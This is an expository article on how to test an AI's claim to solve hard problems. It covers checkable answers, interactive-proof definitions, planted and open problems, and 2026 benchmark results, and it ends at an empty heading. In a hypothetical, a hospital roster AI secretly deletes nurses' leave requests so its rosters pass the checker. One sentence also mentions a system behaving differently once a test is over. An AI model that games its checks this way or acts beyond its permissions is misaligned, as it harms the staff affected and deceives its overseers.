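# Testing an AI's claim that it can solve hard problems: challenges, checkable answers and the limits of demonstration

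## What it means for an AI to prove an ability

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task, such as proving theorems, finding faults in software or planning delivery routes. The company that built the system usually makes the claim, though it sometimes appears in the system's own output. Testing the claim is routine when the examiner can also do the task. A teacher marking an algebra test, for example, compares the students' answers with ones worked out beforehand. Testing is harder when the examiner cannot do the task, because the examiner must decide what would count as convincing when nobody on the examining side has solved the problems or knows how to solve them.

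For many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding it, so a person or program that could never have solved the problem can still verify that an AI's answer is right.

### Checking an answer and finding one

In an ordinary Sudoku, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A larger version could use a 100-by-100 grid, the numbers from 1 to 100 and ten-by-ten blocks, with a few thousand numbers printed in advance as clues. A solver who places a number wrongly may discover the mistake only after hundreds of further placements, and must then go back and try another number. In bad cases, the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of empty cells, and even a fast computer cannot find the solution in a practical amount of time.

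Checking a finished grid is clerical work that requires no skill at Sudoku. The grid has 10,000 cells, and each belongs to one row, one column and one block, so the checker reads 30,000 entries looking for repeats and then compares the grid with the printed clues. A laptop does this in well under a second, while a clerk with a pencil would need a few days.

Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, makes this contrast precise. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and the class NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. Sudoku on grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, because a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every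 problem in NP.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so nobody has proved that large Sudokus are hard in this sense. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026, after AI systems had produced claimed results on related problems that autumn. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported on a 70-page paper that claims to settle Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The paper names an internal Claude model of the AI company Anthropic as its author and does not address P versus NP itself. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made a claim that is closer to puzzles like Sudoku. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice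 of true and false satisfies a logical formula. If the proof survives the independent review that specialists are organising, the algorithm needs less than exponential time even in the worst case, which researchers had long assumed to be impossible, though it would still not be fast in the sense that P requires.

The examiner only needs a puzzle that she could not have solved herself but whose solution she can check. She does not need a theorem that the puzzle is hard for everyone. If somebody published a fast Sudoku method tomorrow, her check would work just as well and a passed test would still show that the system can fill such grids, though doing so would no longer be impressive.

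Many tasks are about as hard to check as they are to do. Judging whether an essay has identified the real causes of a war, for example, takes about as much knowledge as writing the essay, and there is no quick procedure for it.

### Provers, verifiers and what makes a test good

Most of the vocabulary for tests of this kind comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies exchanges between a strong party and a weak one. The *prover* is the party that claims the ability. In a test of an AI system, the prover is the system together with its operator, because the examiner sees only what they deliver together. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his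 account that he steered the project toward a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. If the proof is evidence of an ability, it is primarily evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can do together.

The *verifier* is the person, institution or program that sets the problems and decides whether to accept the claim. A *challenge* is one problem put to the prover. The verifier is usually less capable at the task than the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives an example. A powerful AI system can, in theory, solve every task in some domain of difficult programming problems, but people hesitate to trust its solutions because they cannot follow how it reaches them. A weaker AI system, which people trust but which could not solve the tasks alone, has to establish whether the code meets its specification.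 People then need to trust only the weaker system and the quality of its check.

Some answers are hard to check without a *certificate*, extra material that makes checking easy. A filled Sudoku doesn't need one, because the verifier can inspect the grid directly. But if the prover reports only that a grid has no solution, the verifier has nothing to inspect. Here the certificate could be a written chain of deductions that leads from the clues to a contradiction, in steps small enough for her to follow. In mathematics, a formal proof can serve as the certificate. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step.

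An *oracle* is a source of answers that one can question but not inspect. A commercial AI model is an oracle to anyone who tests it over the internet, because its workings stay on the company's machines. A test of ability doesn't require seeing the workings. In *Proving Computational Ability*, the cryptographers Bellare and Goldreich define a proof of ability in terms of what someone could solve by using the prover as an oracle.

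A test worth running has two properties. *Completeness* means that a prover who has the ability passes. *Soundness* means that a prover who lacks the ability, or makes a false claim, is very unlikely to pass. Small oversights can destroy either property, even with Sudoku. Suppose the examiner makes her puzzles by blanking out cells in finished grids, and marks each answer by comparing it with the original grid. The test is not complete if a puzzle has two solutions, because an able prover may find the other one and fail. Suppose instead that she checks the rows, columns and blocks for repeats but forgets to compare the returned grid with her clues. The test is then not sound, because a prover can pass every time by handing in the same valid grid for every puzzle. Anyone can write out a valid 100 by 100 grid by putting the numbers 1 to 100 in the first row and shifting them along by a suitable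 rule in each row below.

Hammond and Adam-Day state the standard numerical form of the two properties for a verifier who must decide whether a statement is true. If it is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − *c* when interacting with the intended prover. If it is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − *s*, whichever prover is involved. The two error rates *c* and *s* must add up to less than 1, which excludes a verifier who ignores the evidence. A verifier who accepts every claim with probability *q* rejects true claims with probability 1 − *q* and accepts false ones with probability *q*, so the error rates add up to exactly 1.

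Most of the difficulty comes from the words "whatever prover". One honest prover who passes is enough to establish completeness, but soundness has to hold against every prover, including those with tricks the verifier has never thought of, so no number of honest passes is evidence for it. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition also deals with statements about the problem, such as that a piece of code meets its specification, whereas the statement in dispute in a test of ability is about the prover.

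### Correctness, ability and trust

An examiner who receives an impressive answer can ask whether the answer is correct, whether the system can do this kind of task reliably, and whether anyone should trust the system. The examiner can easily mistake a yes to one of these questions for a yes to the next.

A hospital might need a monthly roster for 400 nurses that respects rest periods, qualifications, part-time contracts and leave requests. Its planners often fail to find one, but a short program can check any proposed roster against all the rules in a second. A vendor offers an AI system and, as a demonstration, delivers a roster for March. The program finds no violations, so the roster is correct and the hospital can use it.

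The hospital still doesn't know whether the system can make rosters reliably. The vendor may have run it a thousand times and sent the one good result, experienced planners may have repaired the output by hand, or March may have been an easy month. So the hospital draws 200 months at random from its records, changes the staff lists so that the old rosters no longer fit, and has the system work on them without outside help. It produces a valid roster for 197 of them. This is good evidence that the system can make rosters reliably, at least for months like those in the records. It does not guarantee a valid roster for April, but the hospital can check that roster before using it.

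The hospital then installs the system and gives it access to the personnel database. The rosters keep passing the check, but in August a nurse notices that her leave request has vanished. The system has been deleting leave requests whenever they made a month hard to fill. The checking program read the requests from the same database, so it missed the deletions. The system's ability was real, and the 200 trial months had measured it fairly, but they gave no evidence of what the system would do once it could change the records. Conversely, a system that fills only 90 of the 200 months and plainly reports that it could not fill the rest is bad at making rosters, but it has given no reason for distrust.

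Correct answers can be evidence of a different ability from the one claimed. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed. The solutions were genuine, but they were evidence of a useful ability to search a scattered literature rather than an ability to solve problems nobody had solved.

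How much an examiner must rely on a system's record or its honesty depends largely on how much work it takes to check an answer. The hospital can check every roster, so it hardly needs to know how the system produces them, provided the data used in the check are safe. When a check takes an expert weeks, people will check a sample and rely on the system's record for the rest. When no check exists, they depend on the system, or the company behind it, to report truthfully, and a long run of correct answers on other tasks is only indirect evidence that it does.

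### Where the question came from

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, a mathematical model of a weak examiner questioning a strong, untrusted party. Theorists later showed that a verifier who may ask questions can settle far more kinds of problem than one who works alone. These proofs concerned the truth of statements. Moti Yung studied proofs of computational power in 1989, Bellare and Goldreich generalised his idea in 1992, and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber later interpreted the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation, as an interactive proof. The question became practical for mathematicians in 2026, when AI companies began to announce results that few people could check. In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. NPR's *AI solved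 one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that several mathematicians found the manuscript virtually unreadable. In October OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, with a proof of 1,147 pages. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the physicists reviewing it "do not claim to fully understand". Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and is about 17 million lines long according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). NDTV noted that Anthropic supplied a machine-checked proof with the paper on Valiant's conjecture and warned: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." In The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*,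 Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the assumption about 3-SAT that OpenAI says its system has refuted, said he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. He also worried that such systems might leave people with little to do except verify.

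## Stating the ability that is claimed

"Our system can solve hard problems" is too vague to test. If the system fails on ten problems, its maker can reply, without contradicting the claim, that they were the wrong problems or that the system needed more time. A testable claim specifies in advance the system, the task distribution (the rule for drawing problems), the success rate, the resources allowed and the standard for a correct answer.

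### The five parts of a claim

The vendor of the hospital roster system might advertise "an AI that solves rostering problems human planners can't". In testable form, with invented figures, the claim could read:

> Version 4.2 of the model, run by the vendor's script without human editing, will produce a valid roster for at least 95% of test months. The hospital draws the months at random from its records for 2016 to 2025 and alters the staff lists with its own program. For each month, the system has two hours on one server without internet access and can submit one roster. A roster is valid if the hospital's checking program finds that it breaks none of the 31 rules in the attached list. The checking program reads the leave requests from a copy that the system cannot change.

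The new version no longer mentions human planners. The claim that they would fail is separate, and to test it the hospital would have to give them the same months to plan and a stated time limit.

A model's name is rarely enough to identify the system being tested, because results also depend on the harness, the code that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 on a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with a plain harness that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with one that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for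 the older GPT-5.6 Sol, took one figure from each harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already attributed a gain in the older model's score to retaining its reasoning and compacting long histories.

Resources matter as much as the success rate. A system that solves a problem on only 2.3% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. A vendor can honestly submit only the one success, and the hospital may not care how many rosters the system threw away, but the claim should limit the total time or money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports time alongside success rates on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks and its predecessor 65.7%, and Astra took about 40 minutes on each task while the older model took about 75. The times come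 from simulations.

If one in ten months in the distribution has no valid roster, no system can reach 95%. The hospital can leave such months out or accept a proof that no valid roster exists as a correct answer, but it has to choose before the test.

### From knowing a secret to having a power

By the late 1980s cryptographers could test whether somebody knows a secret, such as the two prime factors of a given large number. Their definition of knowing relied on an *extractor*, a procedure that questions the prover (the party claiming to know the secret) and tries to compute the secret from the replies. Unlike an ordinary questioner, the extractor can save the prover's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. If an efficient extractor succeeds, the prover could have computed the secret by running the extractor on itself.

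Yung's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (1990) extended the idea from secrets to abilities. It describes a scenario in which the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, announces a fast method for factoring large numbers. Cryptologists would demand to see the method, and the agency would refuse. To prove its claim, the agency would have to factor numbers that the cryptologists choose, since anyone can make an enormous number with known factors by multiplying two primes.

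Nobody can ask about every number of a given size, so Yung replaced the exhaustive check with a statistical test on random numbers. His definition also covers a prover who doesn't understand the method but has access to a machine that produces factors. How the machine works doesn't matter, as long as it produces them.

The test relied on Yung's assumption that anyone without special power can factor fewer than half of the numbers in the sample space, and so has almost no chance of factoring three quarters of a large sample. If factoring turned out to be easy, a pass would no longer be evidence of special power.

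### Bellare and Goldreich's definition

Bellare and Goldreich removed the assumption that the problem is hard. Under their definition, a prover has the ability to solve a problem if somebody could use the prover's answers to solve it. They finished their paper in August 1992 and published it in 2011.

The prover and verifier share an input *x*, which specifies the kind of problem. A relation R contains the pairs (*z*, *y*) in which *y* is a correct solution to the instance *z*. A distribution D gives the probability of each instance and includes only instances that have a solution. A verifier tests the ability to solve R under D, with error κ, if she meets two conditions.

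The first condition, *non-triviality*, is that there is at least one prover whom the verifier always accepts. This rules out a verifier who avoids accepting false claims by rejecting everyone.

The second condition, *validity*, requires an extractor that works for every possible prover. The extractor receives fresh instances from D and has to solve the problem itself, using the prover as an oracle. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts this prover. Whenever *p* is greater than κ, the extractor must succeed within an expected number of steps of at most

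|x|ᶜ / (p − κ),

where |x| is the length of the shared input and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the prover. If |x| is 100, *c* is 2 and κ is zero, the limit is 10,000 steps for a prover who always passes and a million for one who passes once in a hundred tests. A prover who rarely convinces the verifier may be of little use as an oracle, and the formula gives the extractor correspondingly more time.

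The error κ is the chance of acceptance that carries no evidence of ability. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, illustrate it with a test in which the prover claims to know how to relabel one network to make it identical to another. The prover sends a scrambled copy, the verifier picks one of the two networks at random, and the prover must match the copy to it. A bluffer can scramble one of the networks and hope that the verifier picks that one, which works half the time, so κ is 1/2. Repeating the test *m* times and accepting only a prover who passes every time reduces the error to roughly (1/2)ᵐ. The extractor's step limit depends on how far the prover's pass rate exceeds κ. With κ at 0.5 and the other figures as before, the limit is a million steps for a prover who passes 51% of the time, the same as for a prover who passes 1% of the time when κ is zero.

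Testers don't need to build the extractor to run a test. A single mathematical proof about the verifier's procedure establishes that the extractor exists, and its existence is why passing the test is evidence of the claimed ability.

The definition has a weaker and a stronger form. The extractor *solves* a problem under D if, given a supply of independently drawn instances, it returns a solution to any one of them. It *strongly solves* the problem if it is given a single instance and solves that one. A locksmith who opens one lock from a crate of a thousand has solved the problem in the weaker sense, but a customer locked out of her house needs someone who can open her particular lock. Both definitions average over D, so neither guarantees that every instance can be solved in reasonable time.

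Some tests also have a *distribution-free* version, in which the verifier can use the same procedure for any distribution she can draw instances from. The result of each test still applies only to the distribution used in it.

### Inverting a one-way permutation

Bellare and Goldreich's first example uses a one-way permutation, a rule that rearranges all strings of *n* bits and is easy to apply but hard to reverse. A toy version raises 3 to a power and keeps the remainder after division by 7. The exponents 1 to 6 give 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each number from 1 to 6 appears once. Finding the exponent from its remainder is easy here because there are only six to try. If a well-chosen prime of many hundreds of digits replaces the 7, a laptop can still calculate the remainder quickly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the exponent in a reasonable time.

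The verifier picks a random string *v* and sends it to the prover, who answers with a string *y*. The verifier then applies the permutation to *y* and accepts if the result is *v*. A prover who can always invert the permutation always passes, so the test is non-trivial.

Validity is harder to establish. Suppose a prover passes one test in a hundred. It may invert 1% of the strings every time and the rest never, or it may invert any string but only on 1% of attempts. The extractor should try many different strings against the first kind of prover and repeat the same string against the second. Because the prover could be either kind, the extractor tries both approaches and several mixtures of them.

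Bellare and Goldreich group the strings by how often the prover inverts them, so that strings in group *i* have a success rate of about 2⁻ⁱ. Since the success rates average *p*, at least one group must contain at least roughly p·2ⁱ/n of all strings. For each *i*, the extractor draws about 1/(p·2ⁱ) strings and puts each to the prover about 2ⁱ times, with both numbers multiplied by a factor polynomial in *n*. The 2ⁱ cancels, so the work for each *i* is proportional to 1/p, and when group *i* is that large, the extractor almost certainly gets an inverse. It recognises the inverse by applying the permutation, as the verifier does.

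The test has error zero even though a prover who guesses blindly passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This is possible because, for such a prover, the formula allows the extractor at least 2ⁿ steps, enough to search through all the strings without any help.

In the second example, the verifier sends 2*n* random strings and accepts only if the prover inverts them all. The extractor can then invert at least one string from a single fixed batch of 2*n* random strings, whereas in the first example it may need to try far more strings.

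A prover who can invert only one string in a million shows the difference between the two tests. It passes the first test once in a million attempts, and the extractor can use it by drawing millions of strings. To pass the second test with *n* at 256, all 512 strings would have to be ones it can invert. Even a prover who could invert half of the strings would pass with probability only 2⁻²ⁿ. Any prover with a chance above 2⁻ⁿ must therefore do better in at least one of the 2*n* positions. For at least half of the strings that could be placed there, it gives the inverse at least occasionally when fresh random strings fill the other positions. The extractor places its own strings in that position one at a time, and a batch of 2*n* random strings almost certainly contains one that the prover sometimes inverts there. Someone who needs a particular string inverted still has no guarantee of success.

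### What acceptance entitles the verifier to believe

The definition concerns *p*, the prover's chance of passing, but the verifier sees only whether the prover passed. If she accepts, either *p* was small and she saw an unlikely event, or anyone who can question this prover freely could solve problems drawn from D with an amount of work that grows in proportion to 1/p. Sample size determines how remote she can make the first possibility, so she has to work out how many challenges she needs.

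The verifier does not learn where the answers come from. Some one-way permutations have a *trapdoor*, a piece of secret information that makes them easy to invert. One use Bellare and Goldreich had in mind was for Alice to identify herself by inverting a permutation whose trapdoor only she knows, which takes no unusual computing power. A company that designs the puzzles for its own demonstration could pass in the same way, so the verifier should ask who chose the family of problems as well as who drew the instances.

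The formal definition covers only part of the five-part claim. R defines what counts as correct, D is the task distribution, and the prover is the system together with everything behind it. The success rate appears only indirectly, through *p*. The prover's resources don't appear at all, because Bellare and Goldreich count each question to the oracle as a single step, however long the prover takes. A prover that takes a year to answer each question can satisfy the definition, so a verifier who cares about speed or cost has to add a limit.

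The extractor must also be able to rerun the prover at will, with each reply independent of the earlier questions. An AI model with fixed weights comes close to meeting this condition if every challenge starts a new conversation. A system does not meet it if it keeps notes between sessions or if its developer updates it every week. If a vendor passes with a temporarily rented supercomputer or the help of a mathematician who has since left, the test may have measured a real ability that is no longer available. The theorem also does not cover a system that behaves differently once it recognises that the test is over.

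Randomness inside the prover causes a subtler difficulty. Bellare and Goldreich, in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, consider a prover whose internal coin tosses make it perfect half the time and almost useless the other half. Its overall chance of passing is above 1/2, but an extractor stuck with one bad set of coin tosses could run for an exponentially long time. They solve this by abandoning slow runs and starting again with fresh coin tosses, which works for all problems with checkable solutions. A buyer of an AI system faces a similar problem if the operator sets it up once, with a random element, and she can never restart it. To avoid this, her test should include several fresh starts.

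The conclusion also holds only for D. A prover who factors random products of two primes may fail on a carefully constructed number, and a roster system tested on ordinary months may fail during a strike. A few problems are exceptions because anyone can turn a particular instance into a random one. In the toy permutation, someone who wants the exponent behind 6 can multiply 6 by a random power of 3, say 3⁴. The product leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and the exponent behind 3 is 1. Subtracting 4 gives −3, which is equivalent to 3 because the exponents repeat every six steps, and 3³ does leave remainder 6. An ability to solve random instances of this problem therefore extends to all of them, but nobody knows a comparable method for nurse rosters.

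### Proving an ability while hiding the method

A prover that answers questions keeps its method private but reveals the answers. In Yung's story, a cryptologist could submit the number that protects a foreign bank's messages and learn its factors. A *zero-knowledge* proof prevents this by convincing the verifier without teaching her anything she could not have computed alone. In Yung's protocol, she picks a random number and first proves that she already knows its factors, without revealing them. The prover then proves in the same way that it knows them too. She learns that the prover can factor her numbers, but she gets no factors that she didn't already know.

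Yung suggested two uses. Someone who has broken a widely used code could warn its users without helping criminals, and the seller of a decryption machine could let customers test it without giving them free decryptions. An AI developer could have both motives, for instance if its system found a new way to attack common software.

Google used a zero-knowledge proof for the first purpose in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer resources. They withheld the circuits, the sequences of quantum operations that carry out the attack. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves damage public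 confidence in cryptocurrencies, so the team wanted outsiders to be able to verify the result without being given instructions for the attack.

Their claim has all five parts. A digital fingerprint identifies each hidden circuit. The task is to add two randomly generated points on a particular curve, which is the most computationally demanding step of the attack. The circuit must be right on at least 99% of inputs. For one of the two circuits, the limits are 1,175 error-corrected quantum bits, 2.7 million resource-intensive operations and 17 million operations in all. An answer is correct if it equals the true sum. To support the 99% figure, a program ran the circuit on 9,024 inputs, which were derived from the circuit's own contents so that the team could not pick convenient ones. A published proof certifies that every output was right.

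Google's proof differs in form from Yung's test. Google proved that it has a circuit with certain properties, which is closer to proving knowledge of a secret than to demonstrating an ability. No existing quantum computer is large enough to run the attack, so nobody could have challenged Google to break a key.

The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reported that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, had built circuits that needed similar resources after reading the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, one of the team, concluded that they should have just published their circuits, partly because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem and reveals that a solution exists. He also thanked Keegan Ryan for finding bugs, since fixed, in the public proof code. Because of these bugs, the program could accept invalid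 circuits and so was not sound, although the cryptographic theory it applied was not at fault.

For AI models, similar techniques could support the first part of a claim, which identifies the system under test. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a provider can attach to each answer a proof that a specified computation produced it, and anyone can check the proof within seconds while designated inputs stay private. Producing the proof takes much longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cites a system that needs around 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters, and describes full proofs as still infeasible. Such a proof would show that the named model, rather than a larger one or a hidden expert, produced the hospital's roster, but the hospital would still have to check the roster against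 its rules.

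## Choosing problems whose answers can be checked

The hospital's program can check any roster because somebody has written down all 31 rules. A verifier with a broader claim to test has to find or invent problems that are just as easy to mark, and the effort of marking limits how many she can use. Marking is easiest when she builds a problem around an answer she already knows, and nearly as easy when she can check a solution directly, as with a finished Sudoku. Problems that an expert has solved but not published are usually harder to mark, and so are open problems, because somebody must first write an automatic check for them. Predictions and experiments are the hardest, since she has to wait for the results. Unfortunately, the problems that are easiest to mark also tend to be the most artificial.

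### Planted problems

In a planted problem, the verifier chooses the answer first and builds the problem from it. Suppose a vendor claims its system can factor large numbers. The verifier secretly picks the primes 6,701 and 8,923, multiplies them and sends the vendor 59,793,023. If the vendor replies with two factors, the verifier multiplies them and compares the result with the number she sent.

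A phone can solve this one instantly by trying fewer than 900 primes, so a serious test needs far longer numbers. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit product of two primes, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A laptop can make a 600-digit product in seconds and check its factors even faster, but no publicly known method can factor such a product on existing computers in a practical time.

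A prover who returned the factors of twenty such products would have an unpublished factoring method, a computer far beyond any that is publicly known, or a copy of the verifier's primes. The verifier can make theft unlikely by generating the primes on a machine that has never been online and deleting them once she has the products, since she can check the answers without them. She can't learn from the factors whether they came from a clever method or an enormous computer, whether the system can do any other mathematics, or whether an AI model did the work at all, since a conventional program could have done it.

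Planting can also make a problem easier than it looks. Suppose she picks two primes that are close together, 10,007 and 10,009, and sends their product, 100,160,063. The prover takes the square root, rounds it up to 10,008 and squares that, which gives 100,160,064. This is 1 more than the product, so the product equals 10,008² − 1², which is (10,008 − 1) × (10,008 + 1). The trick also works on primes of 300 digits if they are this close. Reusing a prime is another mistake, because a computer can quickly find the common factor of two numbers however long they are. In 2012 researchers who had collected millions of encryption keys from the internet broke thousands of them this way, mostly because devices with poor random number generators had produced the same primes.

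The solution to a planted logic puzzle can leak more subtly. In 3-SAT, the problem behind OpenAI's claimed algorithm, a formula is a list of clauses. Each clause has three entries, which are variables or negated variables, and at least one entry must be true. To plant a solution, the verifier secretly sets every variable to true or false, writes random clauses and discards any that her settings violate. Of the eight possible combinations of true and false entries, this removes only the one in which all three are false. In the remaining seven, any given entry is true four times and false three times. A variable she set to true will therefore appear without a negation in about 57% of the clauses that contain it, and one she set to false in about 43%. With enough clauses, the prover can recover the whole solution by counting how often each variable is negated.

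She can remove this clue by also discarding clauses in which all three entries are true. Each entry is then true in three of the six remaining combinations. She can't rule out other clues.

### Solutions that are their own certificate

The verifier can avoid such clues by not planting an answer. She can draw a formula at random or take a real problem, such as next month's roster, as long as she can recognise a solution. In software testing, for example, an input that crashes a program shows that the program has a fault. There is no secret answer to steal, and real problems resemble the work a buyer wants done. However, she no longer knows whether a solution exists, so a blank reply may mean that the system failed or that there was nothing to find.

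She also doesn't know how hard her problems are. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, but that ranking is based on its worst cases, and most of the formulas she draws may be easy. A very simple method nearly always solves a random formula with 1,000 variables and 1,500 clauses. The solver looks for a variable that appears only with a negation or only without one, sets it to satisfy every clause that contains it, deletes those clauses and repeats. Random formulas are much harder at about 4.3 clauses per variable, near the point where they switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

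Some problems that defeat people are easy for ordinary software. Few people could find the shortest route through 100 cities, but free programs usually find it within seconds, so a vendor whose AI does the same has shown very little. The verifier should run the best existing software on her problems before she gives them to the prover. If a free program solves 95 out of 100, an AI that solves 97 is not very impressive.

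### Problems an expert has already solved

An expert who has solved a problem but not yet published the answer can offer a natural problem that certainly has a solution. She also knows roughly how hard it is from how long it took her. The CASP experiment has tested methods for predicting protein shapes in this way since 1994. Its organisers hand out the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not released, or are about to measure. Programs then compare the predicted shapes with the measured ones.

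Marking is harder in mathematics, where the answer is often a proof that specialists have to read. The First Proof exam has this difficulty. *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) describes the exam as built from mathematicians' unpublished research. Such problems are scarce, and each has an answer that could leak. A pass can also show only that the system matches the expert, perhaps at greater speed. If the vendor claims that its system solves problems no expert can, the verifier needs problems that no expert has solved.

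### Open problems with an automatic check

An open problem is one that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has solved, so nobody can steal the solution and no model can have memorised it. But the verifier also has no known answer to compare the AI's answer with, so she needs a check that doesn't require one.

One approach is to use only problems whose solution would be an object that a program can check, such as a network or polynomial with unusual properties. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes this approach in the open-problem collection of *FrontierMath*, where each problem has a checking program written for it. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician must also confirm a solution before it enters the headline count.

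*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the drawbacks of using problems whose answers a program can check. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which leaves no object for a program to examine, and some checking programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. Epoch withdrew two problems in July 2026 because the programs for checking them could have missed correct solutions. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would fail on them. OpenAI, the only buyer of access to the checking programs so far, could in principle submit answers until one passed. This does no harm if a program is sound, but repeated attempts could find a flaw that lets a wrong answer pass.

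Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark requires formal proofs in Lean. A system succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair challenge. Only a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms would be unfair.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom chose the problems he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems that his website listed as open in August 2026. The set has 68 conjectures covering 65 problems. A system gets one attempt at each, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours, and works without human help or internet access.

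Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, which is about infinite networks that are almost two-colourable, and proved problem 126, which is about the prime factors of sums. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 respectively.

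A third result depended on the budget. Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's real prices the attempt cost $405, which was over the budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it.

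Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one attempt out of three. Epoch counted 172 completed attempts at 56 of the conjectures Astra never solved. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run. The scored run's 2 out of 68 is therefore a better guide for someone who plans to give Astra one $300 attempt per problem.

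The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026 was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. The problem set also reflects one mathematician's taste. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Astra's 3% therefore doesn't estimate how often it would solve open problems in general.

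Even so, a fixed list has the advantage of exposing failures. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complained that in AI companies' announcements "successes are announced and failures are not". For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the system behind OpenAI's October 2026 release attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not released data on which problems the system failed to solve, and that only 127 of the solved problems came with machine-checkable proofs. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had since withdrawn three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

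The same release made part of Epoch's list less useful for testing later models. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by OpenAI. Future models may learn these solutions in training, so Epoch can compare them only on the conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

### Forgotten solutions

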